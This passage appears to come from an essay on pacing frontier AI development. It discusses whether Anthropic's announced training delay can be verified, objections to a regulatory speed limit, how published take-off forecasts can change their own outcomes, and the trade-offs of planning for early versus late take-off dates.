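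Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check Anthropic's pause, because they never saw the original November date and won't see when training starts. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying the training by more than a month. The writer accepts that the company probably did delay something, since a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule, including two new models on 9 November.

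Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suspects commercial motives for slowing down, since spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. A delay gives safety researchers the same amount of time whatever its motive, so the difficulty of checking that it is real is the more serious problem. Amodei has proposed that independent evaluators work inside the companies, where they could confirm a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has published figures on how its models' ability to predict text improves during initial training, and wants other companies to do the same so that everyone can compare their pace.

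Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects to the speed limit itself. He argues that it would give enormous power to a regulator that nobody has made trustworthy, and that large companies would shape the rules to keep out smaller ones. These are reasons to write the law carefully, and perhaps to apply it only to the most capable systems, but an unregulated race would still be just as dangerous.

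The value of extra time also depends on what safety work remains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If the remaining work is mostly careful engineering, a year or two could be enough. If it requires discoveries that nobody knows how to make, the pause might end with the hardest problem still unsolved.

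### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast of take-off can look wrong because it persuaded people to slow down. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that take-off will begin in 2027 if nobody slows down, and governments respond by pausing AI development for a year. Take-off doesn't begin in 2027, so the forecast looks wrong even though the 60% may have been right.

A forecaster can sometimes account for how people will react to her forecast. Suppose take-off in 2027 has a 60% chance if people don't slow down, and publishing a probability of *q* creates a probability of *q* that they slow down enough to prevent it. The true chance is then 0.6 × (1 − *q*), so her forecast is accurate only if she publishes 37.5% (0.6 × 0.625 = 0.375).

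A forecast can change what governments do, so there may be no accurate figure to publish. Suppose the chance of take-off is 60% unless governments stop it, and they stop it whenever the published chance is above 50%. Publishing any figure above 50% then makes the true chance zero, and publishing any other figure leaves it at 60%. A forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing the chance of take-off without a slowdown and estimating the chance of a slowdown separately. Lifland and colleagues published the first figure in November. Planners need both, and their own actions may affect the second.

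A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. A company that hears a rival will automate AI research next year may spend more to get there first, and investors may fund it. Publishing an early date therefore doesn't reliably make people more cautious.

### Planning for the wrong date

Planning for too late a date is harder to correct than planning for too early a date. If take-off begins in the second year of a four-year project, the team can't go back and do the one-year project instead. Governments that wait for the uncertainty to clear make the same mistake. Ord compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

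Planning for too early a date also has drawbacks, though many appear only later. Ord expects people to lose credibility if the year they named passes without a take-off, even if they gave it only as one possibility. They may also compromise with the companies and politicians in power today, only for others to be in charge when AI transforms the world. And they may not have trained the students or founded the research fields that would have been useful by then.

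A planner who expects take-off within a year or two can also keep choosing quick projects for too long. If the chance of onset is 20% every year, the one-year package in the example beats the four-year package today, and the same calculation will seem to give the same answer next year. But the team can remove that first half of the risk only once. If the next quick project would remove only another 10 percentage points and the four-year work could remove another 40, the four-year work is the better choice even at a 20% yearly chance of onset.
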